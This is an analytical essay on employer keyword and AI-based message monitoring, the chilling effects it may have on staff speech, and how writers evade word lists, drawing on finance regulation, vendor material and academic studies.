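# Keyword monitoring at work: chilling effects, evasion, and what changes when AI reads for meaning

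## How employers monitor what staff write

Many employers run software over the email and chat messages that staff send on work accounts. The established method is keyword monitoring, in which a program compares every message with a lexicon (a list of words, phrases and matching rules) and flags matches for a person to review. Some employers now add semantic monitoring, in which a language model or similar system judges what a message means, whatever words it uses. Banks and brokers do the most monitoring because their regulators require it. Most published detail about how these systems work therefore comes from finance, and much of it comes from companies that sell them.

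### Why employers read messages

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers. Its main supervision rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires every firm to have written procedures for reviewing its correspondence with outsiders and its internal messages about securities business. A qualified supervisor must review the messages and keep evidence of the review. Brokers once had to review all correspondence about soliciting or carrying out trades. Email made that hard, and in 1998 the regulator let firms design their own procedures. In its 2007 guidance, *Supervision of Electronic Communications*, FINRA told firms to decide how much to review based on risk, and confirmed that nobody has to read every message. Firms must still review some subjects whatever the risk, including customer complaints and order errors.

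Firms have to find certain messages without reading them all, and a word list is the cheap way to do it. FINRA accepts lexicon screening, but each supervisor "is responsible for any deficiency in the system's criteria", as quoted in Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014). British and European firms have a comparable duty under the Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016.

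Banks built systems to catch market abuse and now also use them to monitor conduct in general. 1LoD, a company that runs networks for bank surveillance heads, asked them whether they use message monitoring to look for signs of bad workplace culture. In *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), 89% said yes, compared with 59% in 2024. These figures should be read with some caution. 1LoD does not state how many firms answered, and most of its percentages are multiples of one twenty-seventh, which suggests about 27. It also asked about present use but reported the answers as what banks "will" do. The regulatory push is real, though: in December 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a policy statement that ties bullying, harassment and violence to the test of whether someone is fit to work in finance.

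Employers also monitor messages to prevent leaks, a concern that isn't specific to banks. *Smarter Communications Surveillance with AI*, a white paper from the monitoring software vendor NICE Actimize, cites a 2022 Ponemon Institute study in which 74% of surveyed firms reported that insiders had emailed sensitive data to outsiders without permission. The same study attributed 56% of insider incidents to negligence, such as falling for a phishing email, so security teams watch for mistakes at least as much as for deliberate wrongdoing.

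Monitoring is less clear-cut in labour relations. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes college administrators who read an adjunct professor's comments to students on their personal essays. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the reporter that employers can now assemble "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict what they will do. There is no technical barrier to monitoring union activity, because a lexicon can include a union's name as easily as a client's.

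### How a keyword monitor works

A firm has to collect messages before it can search them for keywords, and collecting them all is difficult. In the 1LoD survey, 22% of firms monitored more than 30 electronic channels, up from 14% two years earlier, and an audit at one large US bank found about 70 more that might need monitoring or restriction. A firm may not notice when it misses a channel. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes a firm that believed for several years that its surveillance covered its trading on one venue, when it did not. That case concerned trades, but a chat channel that never reached the monitor would also produce no alerts and no sign that anything was missing.

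The lexicon comes next. SteelEye's *Lexicon Fundamentals*, a 2025 guide from another vendor, advises tying every entry to a specific risk. "Lift the price" goes under market manipulation, "rumour has it" under information sharing, and "keep it low key" under awareness of a breach. Some entries are fragments, such as "you didn't follow my", meant to catch the start of a customer's complaint about ignored instructions. Harassment and the disclosure of client information also have their own terms.

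The simplest rule matches an exact phrase. A search for "fixing the price" finds that phrase and nothing else, so it passes over "fix the price". Shorten the entry to "fixing" and the monitor also flags everyone who is fixing the coffee machine. People who write lexicons spend most of their effort between these two failures, and they have a handful of tools for it:

- A wildcard is a symbol that stands for any run of letters, so that one entry covers "fix", "fixes" and "fixing". Stemming does much the same job by reducing words to a common root, and fuzzy matching tolerates small misspellings.
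- Boolean operators join terms with AND, OR and NOT. One of SteelEye's examples looks for "do not", "don't" or "dnt" followed by "disclose" or "disclosure", but not followed by "my age".
- A proximity rule requires two terms to stand within a set number of words of each other.

Behavox (2024), also a vendor, set out a complete rule of this kind in comments to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US markets regulator. The rule is meant to catch spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. One group of terms contains "spoof", "layering" and their variants, and the other contains ordinary words such as "you", "algo", "bids" and "market". The monitor flags a message when a term from one group falls within two words of a term from the other. "Those are spoof bids" triggers it. "Those bids are just to spoof" does not, because too many words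 separate "bids" from "spoof". "Those are fake bids" does not either, because "fake" is not on the list. Behavox sells a replacement for lexicons and chose examples that support its case, but it describes the mechanics correctly. The rule checks which words appear and how close together they are, without regard to meaning.

Many firms then apply filters. A rule may cover only trading staff, or only messages that leave the company, or only conversations with four people or fewer. Other filters drop newsletters and the legal disclaimers at the foot of emails. According to NICE Actimize, these disclaimers often contain listed words, so a single email that staff forward ten times can produce ten false alerts.

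Messages that the filters don't remove become alerts. A first-level reviewer reads each message and either closes the alert or passes it to someone more senior, who may open an investigation. In Europe, firms ultimately report suspected market abuse to the regulator in a suspicious transaction and order report. In the 1LoD survey, 80% of firms had 20 or fewer full-time staff reviewing message alerts each day, and about a third of message surveillance staff worked in offshore centres. One global bank told 1LoD that a bank like it might see 650,000 message alerts a year. Over 250 working days, that is 2,600 a day, or 130 for each member of a team of twenty. Software now closes or ranks many alerts before anyone looks at them.

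SteelEye uses the term "keyword fatigue" for what happens when reviewers glance at alerts, close them in batches and skip steps to meet their deadlines. PwC's *Protecting against market abuse and conduct risk* adds that a review team enlarged to handle false alerts may lack the skill and experience to recognise subtle cases.

A lexicon also needs upkeep. SteelEye advises firms to test new rules on old messages before switching them on, because a word like "favor" will match far more messages in a Spanish office, where people write "por favor" all day, than in an American one. According to InvestmentNews' *SROs issue electronic-communications guidance*, the 2007 guidance told firms to keep their terms current and confidential, and suggested random reviews as a supplement. FINRA fined the brokerage Raymond James over its email supervision. According to Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James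 a Timely Reminder of How to Supervise*, the firm never regularly tested its lexicon, and added and removed terms only to reduce the number of false alerts.

Semantic monitoring assesses what a message means instead of matching its words against a list. Behavox trains a general language model further on thousands of sample sentences for each kind of misconduct, then uses it to score new sentences by how closely they resemble the samples. The score is a degree of confidence, and a message becomes an alert when its score passes a threshold. Many firms combine the two methods, using a lexicon to raise alerts and a model to rank them. In all cases, alerts go to a reviewer.

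### Precision, recall and false alerts

A false alert is an alert on a message that breaks no rule. Precision and recall measure how well a monitor performs. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that it flags. A monitor that flagged every message would have perfect recall, and one that flagged only a single obvious confession a year would have perfect precision, but both would be useless.

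In an invented example, a firm's 10,000 staff send 1,000,000 messages a day, 20 of which matter. The firm's lexicon, which covers five topics, catches 12 of the 20 on an average day and raises 2,000 false alerts.

| Invented firm, one day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that matter | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Innocent messages | 2,000 | 997,980 | 999,980 |
| All messages | 2,012 | 997,988 | 1,000,000 |

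Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is 12 out of 2,012, or about 0.6%. If the 2,000 daily false alerts were spread evenly over 10,000 people, each person would be wrongly flagged about once every five working days, or some 50 times a year. But the alerts would fall mostly on people whose jobs involve the listed words.

The lexicon correctly passes 99.8% of innocent messages, but nearly all of its alerts are false alarms because innocent messages outnumber the ones that matter by about 50,000 to one. Better rules help, but they would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of hundreds before most alerts were worth reading.

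Raising precision can also lower recall. SteelEye gives the example of "I just heard that", which might introduce a tip about a takeover or the news that a colleague is leaving. Suppose that in the invented firm this phrase accounts for 500 of the false alerts and one of the 12 catches. Deleting it cuts the reviewers' work by a quarter and raises precision to about 0.7%, but lowers recall to 55%.

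Managers notice false alerts right away because someone has to review them, but they may never learn about missed messages. Random checks find misses slowly. In the hypothetical firm, a reviewer would have to read about 125,000 unflagged messages, on average, to find one of the eight misses. This makes it easy to understand Raymond James's habit of editing its lexicon only to reduce noise. It is also why a firm's claims about recall deserve more suspicion than its claims about precision.

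Real figures for false alerts look even worse than the invented ones. Vendors often quote a rate of 99.99%, which NICE Actimize attributes to a PwC survey and takes to mean that only a fraction of alerts pointed to true risk. The survey is PwC's *Market abuse surveillance survey 2019* (2019), and PwC explained the calculation in *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019), an article for the conference organiser Informa Connect. Seventeen banks had raised more than 40 million alerts in twelve months. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa they raised 11 million, of which about one in 12,000 led to a suspicious transaction and order report and the rest counted as false.

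That definition is harsh, because an alert that led to a warning, a disciplinary case or a closer watch on a trader would still count as false if no report went to the regulator. The 11 million also includes alerts on trades as well as messages, so the figure doesn't show how well word lists perform on their own. It is good evidence that banks review a huge number of alerts for very few reports, but it is close to useless as a measure of how often a keyword monitor is wrong about a message. The white papers that cite it rarely explain this.

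Other estimates of the share of false alerts are higher. RegTech Analyst's *Why legacy surveillance tools are failing compliance teams* covers interviews at 16 financial firms, some of which reported that as many as 99% of their alerts were false. One large global bank had 7,000 alerts from 5.5 million messages in one day, or about one in 800, so the invented firm's rate of one in 500 is not far-fetched. The largest banks in the same research scan between 10 and 20 million messages a day, according to a summary by its publisher, A-Team Insight. Saifr, a vendor, paid for the research and had an interest in large numbers. But people who run these systems also see false alerts as a problem. In the 1LoD survey, 52% of firms called them a high-level challenge and another 41% a medium one.

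### How common message monitoring is

Almost all banks and brokers monitor their trading staff, and monitoring is spreading to other parts of the business. Every firm in the 1LoD survey monitored its markets business. Coverage of wealth management had risen from 36% to 44% in two years, and coverage of retail banking from 14% to 22%.

The most direct official figure for employers in general comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about software that does part of a manager's job. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary from TUAC, the trade-union committee that advises the OECD, reports that 90% of US firms use at least one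 such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries, and that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations.

The 55% figure covers more than written messages. The item on the OECD list reads "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails", which includes call-centre recordings and software that detects an irritated voice. The share of US firms that scan written messages is presumably lower, and the survey does not separate word lists from language models. These figures depend heavily on definitions. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reported the OECD's finding that eight in ten European companies use an automated tool to manage staff. The one-in-four figure in the headline is lower because it concerns decisions that affect working life.

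Surveying workers instead of managers does not settle the question. In Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), a US study, workers under more intensive electronic productivity monitoring also reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe pace and more injuries. But tracking someone's pace differs from reading their email, and workers may not know that anyone reads it. For *WFH* (2022), the campaign group Privacy International examined Microsoft's ordinary office suite and found features that can give an employer access to all communications on the service without the staff's knowledge. Unless a notice law obliges the employer to tell staff, a survey of workers will miss some of this monitoring, and mid-level managers may not know about it either.

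Press coverage in 2026 described employee monitoring as growing but did not measure the growth. In August, the Associated Press wrote that thousands of employers were tracking workers' whereabouts, productivity and communications. In October, Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) called employee monitoring standard practice in multiple industries and credited advances in AI, cameras and sensors. Neither article gave the share of employers that scan messages.

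Finance again has the only detailed count of which methods employers use. Just 8% of the firms in the 1LoD survey had AI fully embedded in their message surveillance in 2026, though 70% were piloting or building it. Firms still used lexicons heavily alongside AI. "People just can't yet get comfortable with one or the other", one head of message surveillance told 1LoD.

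## What counts as a chilling effect

A chilling effect happens when people withhold or weaken lawful or legitimate speech because they fear what may follow from being observed. If monitoring stops a trader from arranging a fraud by email, that is deterrence, as the employer intended, because the speech was unlawful. An employee's silence is not a chilling effect of monitoring either if the employee keeps quiet because the manager never listens.

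Real messages are harder to sort than these two, and scholars disagree about the role of fear in particular.

### A theory about courts and punishment

American judges and law professors developed the idea of a chilling effect to deal with overreaching laws. The legal scholar Paul Freund first used the term in 1951, according to Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). The US Supreme Court took it up over the next two decades, mostly in cases about anti-communist laws and the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court considered an Alabama libel law that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people would then "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", holding back even true criticism because they might fail to prove it in court or couldn't afford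 to try.

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned such remarks into a theory that lawyers still treat as the standard one. In the passages that Penney quotes, Schauer starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Even someone who knows that a statement is lawful must allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise, so the rational response is to say less than the law permits. Schauer called the discouragement of unlawful acts "benign deterrence" and kept the word "chilling" for the discouragement of protected ones. Both work through fear of punishment, which is why Schauer described the whole subject as a branch of decision theory.

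This carries over quite well to an office, with a compliance reviewer in place of the court. The employee knows that a message is innocent, but also knows that a keyword monitor flags words regardless of meaning and that a tired reviewer may misread it. The uncertainty may be worse than under a vague law, which anyone can at least read, because firms keep their keyword lists confidential and staff have to guess which words are on them.

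The legal consequences don't carry over to private workplaces because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private employers. A chilling effect inside a company describes how people behave, and it may break no law. But a threat doesn't have to come from the state to deter people. Youn (2013) defined a chilling effect broadly, as a person being deterred from some action by some possible consequence. The European Court of Human Rights has also named private parties, alongside the authorities, as possible sources of interference, in a Turkish case quoted in a factsheet on chilling effects (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025).

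A rule or a monitor can chill only people who know about it. Karst made this point about uncertain laws in *Chilling Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, and thought real chill was likeliest among institutions that take legal advice. In a workplace, that suggests looking first at people like bank traders, whose employers tell them that somebody reads their messages. Staff who are monitored secretly have nothing to react to, at least until the first colleague gets into trouble.

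### Conformity instead of calculation

Penney thinks Schauer got the psychology wrong. People often don't know what the law says, and many experiments suggest that they don't weigh costs and benefits the way Schauer assumed. If fear of punishment worked as he supposed, research on crime should show strong deterrence effects, but one review that Penney cites rated them "modest to negligible". People also hold back when nobody is threatening to punish them, for example by avoiding encyclopedia articles that are legal to read.

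Penney argues instead that people who are unsure how to act, or who know that someone may be watching, do what they think others would do in their place. On this view, a chilling effect is conformity to a perceived norm. It produces speech as well as suppressing it, because people replace what they would have said with something safe and conventional. *The Conforming Effect*, a 2015 article by Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov, had already argued that surveillance pushes people towards the norms of their group even when they are unaware of conforming.

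The classic evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room with a stationary point of light, which appears to move because of an optical illusion, and asked how far it had moved. People on their own gave widely varying answers. When they sat in groups of three and answered aloud, their answers converged, and they stuck to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone. A new nurse who notices that nobody on the ward writes "understaffed" and starts writing "busy shift" like everyone else may be doing something similar, without ever having estimated any risk.

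Penney's evidence from "watching eyes" experiments is weaker. In these experiments, people behaved better near a picture of eyes, although they knew nobody was looking. This would show a chilling effect where no harm was possible, but Penney acknowledges that some replications failed and that two meta-analyses found no effect on generosity. Later studies support an effect on dishonest behaviour. I wouldn't rely much on this evidence, and the conformity account doesn't depend on it.

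In a newer book, whose introduction is titled *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney lists four factors that strengthen a chill: observation, uncertainty, personalization, and power and authority. Workplace monitoring has all four. The employer reads the messages, staff can't see the lexicon, every message carries its sender's name, and the employer can dismiss the sender. We should therefore expect strong effects at work if the factors do what Penney thinks. The main support is a 2017 study in which Penney asked people online how they would react to several scenarios. Their answers showed the least chill from a new law about online speech, more from surveillance, and the most from a legal threat addressed to them personally. Penney drew a "chilling effects curve" through these results, but a quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three levels, so its shape adds nothing to the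 ranking. The scenarios also differed in more than how personal they were.

The conformity account is also too flexible. Penney uses it to explain silence and bland speech, but also extreme speech in groups where that is the norm. Unless researchers establish a group's norm before they look at its behaviour, almost any result will fit the account. Schauer's account is narrower but easier to prove wrong.

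Calculation is probably most plausible at work, where staff sign a monitoring policy, know roughly what the employer dislikes, and would be penalized individually. Penney accepts that deterrence theory still helps to explain chill where surveillance targets particular people. A workable definition therefore includes fear but doesn't require calculation. An employee who writes what everybody else writes because of a vague worry about standing out is holding back because of being observed, just as much as one who works out the odds.

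### Four hard cases

Suppose a trader stops discussing rigged prices in monitored messages. If the trader has also stopped rigging them, monitoring has deterred misconduct. If the rigging continues, the trader is evading the monitor, and the bank has lost evidence without preventing anything. A chilling effect occurs when an honest trader, who used to ask colleagues whether a price looked rigged, stops asking because he assumes "rigged" is on the keyword list. This harms the bank, which badly wants its traders to raise that question. All three cases look the same in the message archive because the word disappears in each.

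A nurse stops writing "understaffed" in messages to managers. The word is lawful and useful, so if the nurse drops it for fear of being marked as a troublemaker, this is the clearest chilling effect of the four cases. But the hospital may instead have hired more nurses, or the nurse may have written the word twenty times, seen nothing change, and given up, which is ordinary workplace silence. People kept quiet at work long before software read their messages. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they hold a minority view keep it to themselves for fear of isolation, and others then hear that view less and less.

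Monitoring has a chilling effect when it stops a nurse from writing a word the nurse would have written if the employer had never started monitoring. Whether the nurse would use the word again if monitoring stopped tomorrow is a worse test, because avoiding it may have become a habit on the ward. Sherif's subjects kept their group's answer even after the group had gone.

An engineer softens "this bracket will crack" to "we may want to revisit the bracket margins". A definition that covers only missing speech would exclude this, because the engineer did speak. For Penney it is a central example of a chilling effect, and Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) also allows for it. According to its abstract on LexBlog, fearful speakers often express themselves less or differently.

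The law professor Suneal Bedi, quoted in Policinski's Freedom Forum column *Chilling Effect*, argued that a chill that changes only the tone of speech may make it more civil and lead to more thoughtful exchanges. That works if the reader still believes the same thing. A manager who reads an engineer's warning that a bracket will crack stops production, while one who reads a suggestion to revisit margins may put it on next month's agenda. If the milder sentence would lead a reasonable manager to act differently, the engineer has self-censored, even though the manager received the message.

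A clerk might telephone the accounts department instead of writing that an invoice looks odd. Calling may simply be quicker. But if the clerk calls because an email containing "fraud" might start an investigation with the clerk's name on it, this is a channel shift made out of fear. It is a chilling effect on email, because fear stopped the clerk from writing a lawful message, but it isn't self-censorship, because the clerk still raised the concern. Without the email, nobody else can read the concern later, and the clerk can't prove having raised it. If the clerk is in on the fraud, the same call is evasion. Honest and dishonest people both use coded language and channel shift, so an employer can infer very little about a person from the method alone.

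### A simple choice model

Schauer's way of thinking is easy to write down. In 1974 Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in a passage that Penney quotes, had already described speech under a vague law as carrying an "expected punishment cost", which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Suppose an employee has something lawful but awkward to say, such as that a project is going to miss its safety deadline. Each way of saying it has a value, a chance of trouble and a cost in effort. The employee picks the option with the highest result from this sum:

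value − (chance of trouble × loss) − effort

All the numbers here are invented. Trouble would cost the employee 200, on a scale where being plainly understood is worth 10.

| Option | Value | Chance of trouble | Chance × 200 | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | 10 | 6% | 12 | 0 | −2 |
| Coded language | 8 | 1% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Another channel | 7 | 0.5% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Silence | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

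A monitored employee's best option is coded language. It is worth a little less than plain words because some readers will miss the point, but it avoids most of the risk. Plain words are the worst option, worse than saying nothing, so an employee with no shared shorthand and nobody to phone, such as someone in their first week, would stay silent. Counting only silence would miss most of the response to monitoring among longer-serving employees.

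The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. With everything else fixed, the employee uses plain words if the loss from getting in trouble is below 60, coded language if it is between 60 and 400, and another channel if it is between 400 and 1,000. Above 1,000, the employee says nothing. A contractor whose visa depends on the job has more to lose than a manager near retirement, so the two can behave quite differently even with the same news and the same monitor. This is one simple way inequality can shape chilling effects, a subject raised in the title of Levy's *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a published response to Penney.

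The calculation uses the employee's own estimate of the risk. At a loss of 200, an employee is better off using coded language whenever they put the risk of plain words above 2.5%. The true risk may be far lower, since reviewers close the great majority of alerts without acting. But employees rarely see those figures, and they do hear about colleagues who are called in for a meeting.

The model leaves out norms, trust, habit and concern for others. Without norms, it can't account for a nurse who copies the ward's vocabulary without thinking about risk. Adding a penalty for breaking norms would only relabel whatever people did, unless the penalty could be measured in advance. Trust affects two of the model's numbers at once, because staff who trust their manager expect both less trouble and more good to come from speaking. Habit can keep a euphemism in use after the risk has passed. The model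 also assumes that employees care only about themselves, but a real employee may keep quiet to protect a colleague whom the message would expose, or write as plainly as possible, at great personal risk, because a patient is in danger.

### Why silence is hard to measure

An employer's archive contains only what people wrote. If "understaffed" appears half as often in a hospital's messages after monitoring starts, there may be fewer shortages, or nurses may be using other words, telephoning, or saying nothing, and the count doesn't show which. Asking people is better but still unreliable, because those who conform without noticing can't report it and the most afraid are the least likely to fill in their employer's questionnaire.

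American courts have run into the same difficulty. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), anti-war and civil rights activists sued over the army's files on political protesters. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four (Askin 2009, *chilling effect*). The majority reasoned that the plaintiffs were obviously not chilled, since they were willing to identify themselves by suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed another surveillance claim as resting on "self-inflicted injuries". Judges have some reason for caution, because a claim about unspoken words is easy to make and hard to check. But they have sometimes set a test that a truly silenced person could never pass, because they treated the act of suing as proof that the person was not silenced.

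A convincing study needs an independent measure of what people would otherwise say. Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, got one by asking Americans for their views on gender and race, and whether they were willing to publish those views online. Participants who knew their answers might be published expressed less conservative views. The gap between private opinions and public statements can be used to measure silence. The researchers registered their design in advance, so they couldn't pick a convenient measure afterwards. However, the participants were online volunteers discussing politics, with no employer involved.

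Evidence of a chilling effect also needs a comparison, since people's behaviour changes for many reasons. In his best-known study, Penney counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits fell suddenly by about a quarter. Penney also tracked three groups of less sensitive articles, on security, infrastructure and generally popular subjects, and found no significant fall. This is the right design, but the comparisons vary in quality. The statistical model fitted only the infrastructure group. For the popular articles, the estimated fall was 1.7 million views, more than twice the fall for the terrorism articles, but so uncertain that it could easily have been chance. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the infrastructure articles. The study is also about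 reading under government surveillance, which is quite different from writing to one's boss.

No study in this group tests workplace keyword monitoring. A good one could follow a hospital group that introduces monitoring one ward at a time, in random order, and use staff rosters to identify the shifts that were short of nurses. Suppose nurses on the monitored wards report the shortage in writing on 60 of every 100 short shifts before monitoring and 30 after, while on the wards still waiting the figure falls from 60 to 55. Five of the 30 lost reports would have been lost anyway, so monitoring accounts for the other 25 per 100 short shifts. Researchers would then read the nurses' other messages for shortages described in different words, and use an anonymous survey, run by outsiders, to estimate how many of the remaining missing reports were made by telephone and how many were never made.

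The same hospital could also test Schauer's explanation against Penney's. It could show some wards accurate figures on how rarely an alert harms anyone, and show other wards ordinary messages in which senior nurses write "understaffed". If nurses start using the word again after seeing the figures, they were weighing a risk, as Schauer argues; if they do so after seeing the messages, they were following a norm, as Penney argues.

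## Changing the words: coded language and avoided terms

A keyword monitor looks for particular words, so the easiest way for staff to respond is to use different ones. They can then send more or less the same message to the same reader through the same channel. How well this works depends on what they know about the monitor's word list.

Some word lists are public. Investors score company reports with lists that anyone can download, and some employers give staff a list of words to avoid, as Google did. Other lists are secret but easy to test, because a sender can find out whether an email arrived. A bank's lexicon is confidential and harder to test, because the sender of a flagged message usually sees no sign of it, though traders can still guess much of the list.

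When a lexicon is secret, staff have to guess which words it flags, and this restricts honest staff more than dishonest ones. Suppose the lexicon has 100 terms. Staff who could read it would avoid only those 100. Staff who can't might avoid 300 words that sound risky, including 200 that would never have raised an alert. A trader who is fixing prices only has to avoid the few words that describe the scheme. Secrecy probably makes evasion less accurate, but it also leads careful people to avoid words the employer never listed.

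### How much meaning each substitute loses

Suppose a buyer in a purchasing department thinks a supplier is paying kickbacks to a manager and wants to tell a colleague without writing "kickback".

The buyer could misspell "kickback." The colleague would still understand the message, and so would an investigator who opened it two years later. But a search of the archive for "kickback" would miss the message, so the investigator might never open it.

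A euphemism such as "the holiday fund" works only if the sender and recipient already know what it stands for. Anyone else sees a message about holidays, and an investigator would need the sender or recipient to explain the phrase.

The buyer could also write vaguely that the contract "has some unusual features". Then even the colleague can't tell whether the problem is a bribe or an odd delivery date, and nobody can work it out later because that information isn't in the message.

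In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested language models rather than people. They found that a text loses meaning as the writer alters more words, and that it does so much faster with code words and paraphrases than with changed spellings.

Honest employees are likely to write vaguely rather than misspell a monitored word, even though vagueness loses the most meaning. They have every reason to avoid looking guilty, and a reviewer who finds a deliberate misspelling knows that the writer was hiding something. A vague sentence looks like ordinary office prose.

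Researchers have measured respelling mostly on social media. Instagram restricted hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, and users began to post under altered spellings. In *#thyghgapp*, a study summarised in Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues found that posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community did. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues examined more than two million posts for *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) and found that variant spellings became more common over time.

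Georgia Tech also claimed in its headline that banning words makes things worse, but this comparison can't show that, because the most troubled users may have been the most determined to keep posting. The finding that respelling spread and lasted is firmer, but it may not apply to offices. An Instagram user who posts under a restricted tag risks losing some of the audience, while an employee who misspells a word on a work account does it under their own name and risks losing their job.

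### What companies did when a word list came out

The best causal evidence on avoided words comes from company reports. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied 359,819 annual and quarterly reports that 13,763 companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2003 and 2016. Instead of reading these reports themselves, many investors use programs that download them in bulk and score their tone, often by counting negative words, so companies have a financial reason to care which words are counted. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the fund manager Man Group, was coached to avoid phrases that such programs might pick up.

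For years the standard list of negative words was the Harvard psychological dictionary, which was designed for general English. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list for finance, after finding that almost three-quarters of the words the Harvard list treats as negative, such as "liability", aren't negative in a financial report. Programs soon began using the new list. This gave Cao and colleagues something close to an experiment, because the words that counted against a company changed while its duty to report stayed the same. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the newly listed words after 2011, and should have had no new reason to avoid the Harvard ones.

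Cao and colleagues used the regulator's download records to estimate how many machine readers each company had. They counted a computer as a machine reader if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day. For each report, they averaged the machine downloads of the company's reports over the previous four quarters, to reflect what the company could have expected when writing it. Machines made 39% of all downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. The hedge funds Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma were the heaviest users.

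Until 2011, the third of reports with the most machine readers and the third with the fewest followed the same trend in their use of the new list's words relative to the Harvard words. After that, the heavily machine-read companies cut the newly listed words faster. The table shows, in words per 10,000, the estimated change after 2011 associated with one standard deviation more machine readership, or about six times as many machine downloads. Where there is a range, one figure comes from comparing companies within an industry and the other from comparing each company with its own past.

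| Type of word | Average per 10,000 words | Change after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, Loughran-McDonald list | 163 | −9 to −11 |
| Negative, Harvard list | 404 | +2 to +5 |
| Litigation, such as "claimant" | 97 | −10 |
| Uncertainty, such as "approximate" | 143 | −3 to −4 |
| Weak commitment, such as "possibly" | 52 | −5 to −6 |
| Strong commitment, such as "must" | 30 | −1 |

The fall in listed negative words is about 5% of the average, or 0.15 standard deviations. This is small for any one report, but it is clear in the data and appears only after the new list came out. Harvard words rose slightly, though the rise is statistically significant only when each company is compared with its own past. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that managers replaced listed negative words with others that the programs didn't count. A person reading such a report would have found it about as gloomy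 as before.

The other rows matter more for honesty. Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of litigation, uncertainty and commitment words, and companies with many machine readers cut back on words from all of them. Litigation words and weak words such as "possibly" and "could" each fell by about a tenth. Hedges show how sure the writer is, so a report with fewer of them may have lost information as well as negative tone.

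Cao and colleagues also ranked the words on the new list that companies dropped most. "Restatement" (a correction of published accounts), "declined", "misstatement", "late" and "omitted" were among the ten with the largest percentage falls, which ranged from 10% to 35%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between companies, because it compares all reports from 2004 to 2010 with all those from 2012 to 2016. The earlier period includes the financial crisis, when companies had more bad news to report. The main result held when the researchers checked for this by accounting for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

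Companies also seem to have weighed the risks of avoiding listed words against the benefits. In the industries where lawsuits are most likely, the shift away from those words was about 40% smaller, presumably because investors can sue over a misleading report. Companies about to raise money shifted more than others, but that difference could be due to chance.

One weakness is that machine readers were not spread at random, since large and heavily traded companies attract more of them. Another is that Loughran and McDonald had circulated their paper from 2009, so 2011 is only an approximate starting date. That would tend to blur a break in the data rather than create one. The new list also predicted share prices less well after 2011, as one would expect if companies had learned to avoid its words, but published methods of predicting share prices often become less accurate anyway.

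In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of word order and how words affect each other, rather than only counting them. In a later test, Cao and colleagues used a version trained on financial text to classify each sentence in the part of the annual report where managers discuss their results. The regulator had stopped publishing download records by then, so they estimated machine readership in two ways, from the share of a company's stock held by investors that had advertised AI jobs and from the supply of IT graduates in the states where its investors had their head offices. On both measures, companies with more AI-equipped investors cut their share of negative sentences by more after 2018.

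Swapping a single word would often not be enough, because the model scores whole sentences. Companies must have rewritten sentences, left out bad news, or had less bad news to report, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also uses less data than the main study, with around 6,500 yearly observations and only 2019 to represent the period after BERT. Still, it suggests that writers can adapt to a model that scores meaning when they can test their drafts on it. Google had published BERT's code, so a company could score its drafts before filing them. Employees normally can't run their employer's monitor on an email before sending it.

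These findings concern corporate filings, not staff messages. Lawyers and investor-relations teams have weeks to work on a report, the word list is public, and the reward is a better share price. A nurse writes a message in seconds without knowing the list, and is more worried about being disciplined than about any reward. The study is strong evidence that writers avoid listed words when they know the list and gain from doing so, but it can't show how often employees do the same.

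### Respelled words and code names at work

In May 2025 Microsoft staff noticed that some of their emails weren't arriving. Employees sent test messages and shared the results with The Intercept. Emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" arrived hours late or not at all. Emails with "Palestinian" or a deliberate misspelling of "Palestine" went through, and so did emails that mentioned Israel.

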